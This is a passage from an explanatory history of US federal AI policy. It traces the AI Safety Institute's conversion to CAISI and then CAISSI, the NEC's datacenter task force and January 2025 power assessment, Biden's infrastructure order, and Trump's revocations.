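Published criticism of Biden's AI staff mostly concerns people other than Kelly. Pirate Wires reviewed the careers of 35 former Biden officials who had worked on AI policy and found that most of the leading ones had gone to universities and think tanks, though some had joined AI companies. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* mocked Anthropic as the Democrats' own AI company. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), based on government records, contains the most serious allegation. It reports that Jason Matheny, who worked in the White House before becoming RAND's president, and staff he brought in had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. Some critics called this a conflict of interest. Matheny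 left the White House in June 2022, more than a year before the AI Safety Institute existed, so the story is not evidence about Kelly's conduct there.

### From safety institute to "Super Intelligence" center

In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced plans to turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to slides from NIST (2025), CAISI would remain within NIST and serve as the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. By March 2026 its priorities included spreading the use of American AI at home and abroad, tracking competition with China and protecting American systems from adversaries, its chief of staff said at a meeting (NIST, 2026).

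The center changed its name again in the fall of 2026, after Trump adopted "Super Intelligence" as his term for AI. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still includes voluntary agreements with developers and tests for dangers to national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Kelly's institute tested for similar dangers, but the center's other duties have changed more. It also evaluates foreign AI systems for hidden malicious behavior and opposes "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. In 2026 it assessed at least two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Its listed government partners include OSTP and several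 departments but not the NEC.

NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on September 30, 2026, describes six small teams, none of them hiring. They cover the security of AI agents, chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, assessments of the most advanced models, the use of AI in real workplaces, and partnerships. Companies still voluntarily submit their models for testing before release.

The center has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 Collin Burns left the post after less than a week, according to 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (2026), and the Associated Press reported that the administration had fired him. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and gave no public reason. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also became acting head of the center, a Commerce Department spokesperson said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Raman had taken office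 at NIST only on June 30.

The center officially reports to Raman, but the White House has been taking more control. In October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the head of OSTP, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that political appointees will soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more of the money and attention it needs.

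The center had also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It has since resumed some publishing. On November 24 it released a draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much AI improves people's performance at a task. This testing advice does not replace the results for individual models that Congress had asked about.

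## From the AI order to data centers, 2024 and after

While Kelly was setting up the AI Safety Institute, other agencies worked through the rest of the AI order. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) counted more than 100 actions assigned to over 50 federal bodies. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024), issued on the order's first anniversary, agencies had completed every action due that year on schedule.

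That record is a little less impressive than it sounds. Biden set no deadlines for the independent regulators, so their inaction did not count as late. Harris and Jaikaran give July 26, 2024, as the deadline for a national security memorandum. Biden did not sign it until October 24, though his aides may have sent him a draft in time.

### What the economic provisions produced

The Labor Department published its voluntary principles and best practices for using AI at work, and two guidance documents to help employers and federal contractors comply with existing worker-protection laws. Kelly had expected agencies to make the principles a condition of some federal funding, but the White House did not report that any agency had done so, or that employers had changed how they used AI.

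The fact sheet's entry on workers doesn't mention the Council of Economic Advisers' report on AI and the labor market, although the claim that agencies had finished everything implies that the council delivered it. In October 2024 Biden asked the council for another analysis, on the market for AI talent, which was due in April 2025, after his term ended.

OMB asked for public comment on how agencies handle personal information they buy and on how they could better assess privacy risks. The AI order had required OMB to consult the NEC director on the second subject. Requests for comment don't change rules by themselves, and Biden had less than three months left in office when the fact sheet came out.

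The research computing pilot had given over 150 research teams in 34 states access to computing power and other resources, for work on subjects such as deepfake detection and medical diagnosis. But Kelly had presented the pilot as a response to the high cost of entering the AI market, and the number of research teams is little evidence that any small company became a stronger competitor.

OMB's guidance on buying AI, published in the fall of 2024, probably had the best chance of helping competition, because agencies had to follow it. But it was only a few months old when Biden left office.

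### The datacenter task force

By September 2024 the White House was concentrating on finding enough electricity for AI, a problem Biden had barely addressed in the AI order. On September 12 it held a roundtable with twelve industry representatives, including Altman, Amodei, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, executives from Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and the heads of the power companies AES and Exelon.

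Brainard brought three of her staff: Navtej Dhillon, a deputy director of the NEC; Neelesh Nerurkar, its senior adviser for energy and climate; and Jack Groarke, a senior policy adviser. No other White House office sent a larger group. The official list of participants for the May 2023 meeting with AI executives had included Brainard but none of her staff.

After the roundtable, the White House announced a Task Force on AI Datacenter Infrastructure, led by the NEC, the NSC and Reed's office. It was the first AI project the NEC had helped lead since the AI order.

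The task force could press agencies to assign enough staff to data center projects, name a single contact for developers and treat the projects as a priority. It could also look for laws that needed changing. But it could not issue a permit or make a utility connect a customer. Other bodies had the practical tools:

- The Permitting Council, which coordinates federal reviews of large projects, could set timetables and give agencies money to speed up reviews of clean energy projects.
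- The Energy Department could offer loans, grants and technical help, including advice on reusing closed coal plants.
- The Army Corps of Engineers could identify "nationwide permits," which give quick approval for work in wetlands if a project meets standard conditions.

Much of the delay was also outside federal control. The federal government does not generally regulate data centers as such, and state and local governments decide zoning and land use.

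In January 2025 the NEC reported that the task force had advised several developers on important projects, coordinated with agencies on staffing and contacts, and met with grid operators and technology companies about software that could speed up grid connections. The NEC did not name any data center that had opened or received a permit sooner as a result, but four months was a short time in which to expect one.

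### The memorandum's task for the NEC

In October 2024, Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden 2024). Most of it concerned defense and intelligence agencies, but Biden also gave the NEC director a task to lead, which he had not done in the AI order. Brainard had 180 days to coordinate an assessment of the American private sector's competitive advantage in AI. The assessment was to cover the sources of that advantage and the risks to it, and recommend policies in response. Biden suggested examining five areas: chips, capital, skilled workers, computing power and its electricity needs, and institutions with enough money and data to develop the most advanced models.

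He gave the chief of staff's office the more operational job of coordinating efforts to streamline permits, approvals and incentives for AI infrastructure. So the NEC would analyze the problem, and Zients's office would push the agencies to fix it. But the NEC also helped lead the task force working on the same permits.

Brainard (2024), in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum*, argued that the United States had lost other critical technologies to foreign countries for lack of public support. She called the growth in computing power one of the most pressing needs and said that AI data centers would have to run on clean energy. Her emphasis was now on building, but she wrote that the work "must be governed by the critical guardrails" that Biden had established in 2023.

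The 180 days would have ended on April 22, 2025, three months into the next administration.

### The January 2025 assessment

On January 14, with a week left in Biden's term, the NEC published part of the assessment. The White House's *AI Assessment* (2025) is a 14-page paper on power and permitting, so it mainly covers one of the five suggested areas. It still dates the October memorandum to "last month," which suggests that staff wrote much of it in November.

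Its main forecast was that data centers would grow from about 4.4 percent of US consumption in 2023 to between 7 and 12 percent by 2028. This came from an Energy Department study, *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), which gave a range of 6.7 to 12.0 percent. The NEC paper made two mistakes in reporting the forecast. Its summary calls the figure a share of "energy consumption," but the researchers measured electricity, which is only part of the energy the country uses. One of its tables also lists the 2028 range under 2030.

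Shehabi and colleagues estimated that data centers used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023 and would use between 325 and 580 in 2028. The range is wide because nobody knew how many AI chips manufacturers would ship, how heavily companies would use them or how they would cool them. The team built its estimate from the equipment installed in data centers. This method avoids the inflated totals that can come from counting every proposed project, but it relies on limited public data and private market research.

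The forecast has held up so far. An update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), puts the share at 4.7 percent in 2024, near the low end of the earlier projection. Its central estimate for 2028, 464 terawatt-hours, is in the middle of the range the NEC used. For 2030 it projects a share of 11.8 percent, within a range of 9.5 to 15.3 percent.

One private forecast in the NEC's table, from Wells Fargo, looks less reliable. The bank expected AI alone to use 652 terawatt-hours in 2030, about as much as Smith and colleagues now expect all data centers to use.

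The NEC paper's summary also states that "interconnection took a median of five years for projects in 2023," in a passage about the strain that data centers put on local grids. The figure comes from *Queued Up* (2024), an annual study of new power plants and energy storage, and measures the time from a plant's first request to its commercial operation. It doesn't measure how long a utility takes to connect a data center, though the wait still matters to data centers because they need the electricity. For power projects completed in 2024, the typical time was slightly shorter, at 55 months, according to the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2025).

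The NEC estimated that building a new transmission line takes four years on average, as does the most thorough type of federal environmental review. A wetlands permit takes a year and a half to two years. Developers can usually seek these approvals at the same time, so the delays overlap.

The NEC set out three principles for building AI infrastructure. The first was clean power, to meet Biden's goal of a pollution-free electricity sector by 2035. The second was low costs for consumers, as factories and electric vehicles would also be using more electricity. The third was competition. The NEC noted that computing for a single advanced model had cost OpenAI $78 million and Google $191 million, and that such costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year since 2016. At that rate, a training run that cost $78 million would cost about $1 billion three years later.

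These principles can conflict. Requiring clean power limits the choice of suppliers, which can slow construction, and the companies most able to build quickly are usually the largest. The NEC did not say which principle should take priority.

### What the infrastructure order took up

Biden signed the infrastructure order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on the day the NEC published its paper. He directed the Defense and Energy departments each to find at least three federal sites, if possible, that companies could lease for advanced AI data centers. Construction was to start by January 2026, and the data centers were to reach full capacity by the end of 2027. The companies would pay all the costs and obtain enough new clean power to match their electricity use hour by hour. They would also have to sign an agreement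 with the AI Safety Institute on evaluating models, which would have made Kelly's voluntary arrangement a condition of the lease.

Most of the NEC's six recommendations have a counterpart in the order:

| The NEC's recommendation | What Biden ordered |
|---|---|
| Keep assessing AI's power needs and its effect on electricity costs | The Energy Department to report within 180 days on data centers and electricity prices |
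| Reuse grid connections at former coal plants | The Energy Department to look for spare grid connections and for fossil fuel plants where clean power could replace some output |
| Exempt more types of project from full environmental review | Agencies to look for new exemptions within 60 days and propose them within 120 |
| Make the Permitting Council a single point of contact | Each permitting agency to name dedicated staff; the council to tell developers about faster reviews |
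| Explore nationwide wetlands permits | The Army to list usable permits within 180 days and create new ones where appropriate |
| Avoid rules that encourage consolidation | Officials choosing companies for federal sites to consult the attorney general about competition |

Biden's actions most closely matched the NEC's recommendations on environmental exemptions and wetlands permits. He did not go as far as the NEC's recommendation for a single point of contact, because a developer would still have had to deal with a separate official at each agency.

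The NEC's paper and the order probably overlap because both drew on the work of the task force, which the NEC had helped to lead. The overlap does not prove that the paper shaped the order, since the two came out together and the White House had already announced work on coal sites, wetlands permits and the Permitting Council in September.

Biden did not assign the NEC director any task in the order, but he told the national security adviser to convene agencies on nuclear exports and advise on whether sites raised security concerns. He mentioned the task force once, when he told the Permitting Council to consult it about reaching small developers, and gave its date as October 29 instead of September 12.

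### The dispute over large companies

Critics disagreed about how the administration was helping the largest AI companies, and antitrust advocates thought it was doing too little to restrain them. In January 2024, Brainard met 14 of these critics and other outside experts, including representatives of two groups behind the letter sent to her the month before. According to the White House (2024), they brought up the concentration of chips, computing power, cloud storage, talent and data in a few companies, and called for scrutiny of partnerships and investments. Officials from the FTC and the Justice Department also attended.

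Some investors thought the administration's rules would protect the largest companies from start-ups. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm, endorsed Trump in July 2024. Fortune (2024) listed AI among their three main arguments that Biden would stifle innovation. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes Horowitz complaining that the White House thought start-ups were "not going to be important" and that only a few companies would be able to build large models. He was criticizing the White House's inner circle rather than the NEC in particular.

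The NEC's written positions don't fit that charge. In January 2025 it recommended that agencies help new companies enter the market and avoid granting waivers to dominant ones. Biden's infrastructure order also included some protections for small companies. The departments were to choose at least one proposal from a group of small or medium-sized organizations, if a qualified group applied and the choice served the public interest. Data center owners were to plan to offer spare computing power to start-ups on nondiscriminatory terms.

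The NEC probably wanted more competition, but the policy still favored companies with a lot of money. Few small companies could afford to build an advanced data center, buy new clean power for it and pay for the environmental reviews. The September roundtable had the same bias, since most of the AI companies there were already among the largest. Sharing spare capacity might have reduced the large companies' advantage, though they would not have had to share any capacity they reserved for training their own leading models.

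### The revocations

Trump revoked the AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, through Executive Order 14148. In their 2024 platform, quoted by Techdirt, Republicans had promised to revoke the "dangerous executive order that hinders AI innovation" and objected to its "radical ideas." According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their competitors.

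This argument, like the free-market criticism of 2023, applies better to the order's safety reporting rules than to the economic sections closest to the NEC.

Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, defended the administration's approach in *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, a New York Times interview with Ezra Klein. He said the administration had been "building a foundation for something that was coming" after it left office, which the next administration would have to deal with. Klein was frustrated that officials who expected such a powerful technology within a few years did not have bigger plans for it. Buchanan's defense reasonably describes what an executive order can do, but it also shows how much the policy depended on a successor who had promised to repeal the order.

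The infrastructure order lasted longer, until July 23, 2025, when Trump revoked it in Executive Order 14318, according to the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The deadline for choosing companies to build on the federal sites had passed about three weeks earlier. Trump also wanted more data centers. Biden had expected companies to cover their own costs, but Trump's order, published by the White House, directed the Commerce Department to offer qualifying projects financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. The department was to consult OSTP and other agencies. The revocation also ended Biden's lease conditions on clean power and on computing for start-ups.

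Some federal oversight of AI returned in 2026, after a new advanced model led Trump officials to reconsider the risks. Under an executive order from early June, the administration drew up a process for companies to voluntarily submit models to the government before release. In August it invited staff from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies to a meeting to review the finished framework, as Schwartz and Palazzolo reported for The Information. The Office of the National Cyber Director was to host the meeting, and the NEC does not appear to have played a leading role.
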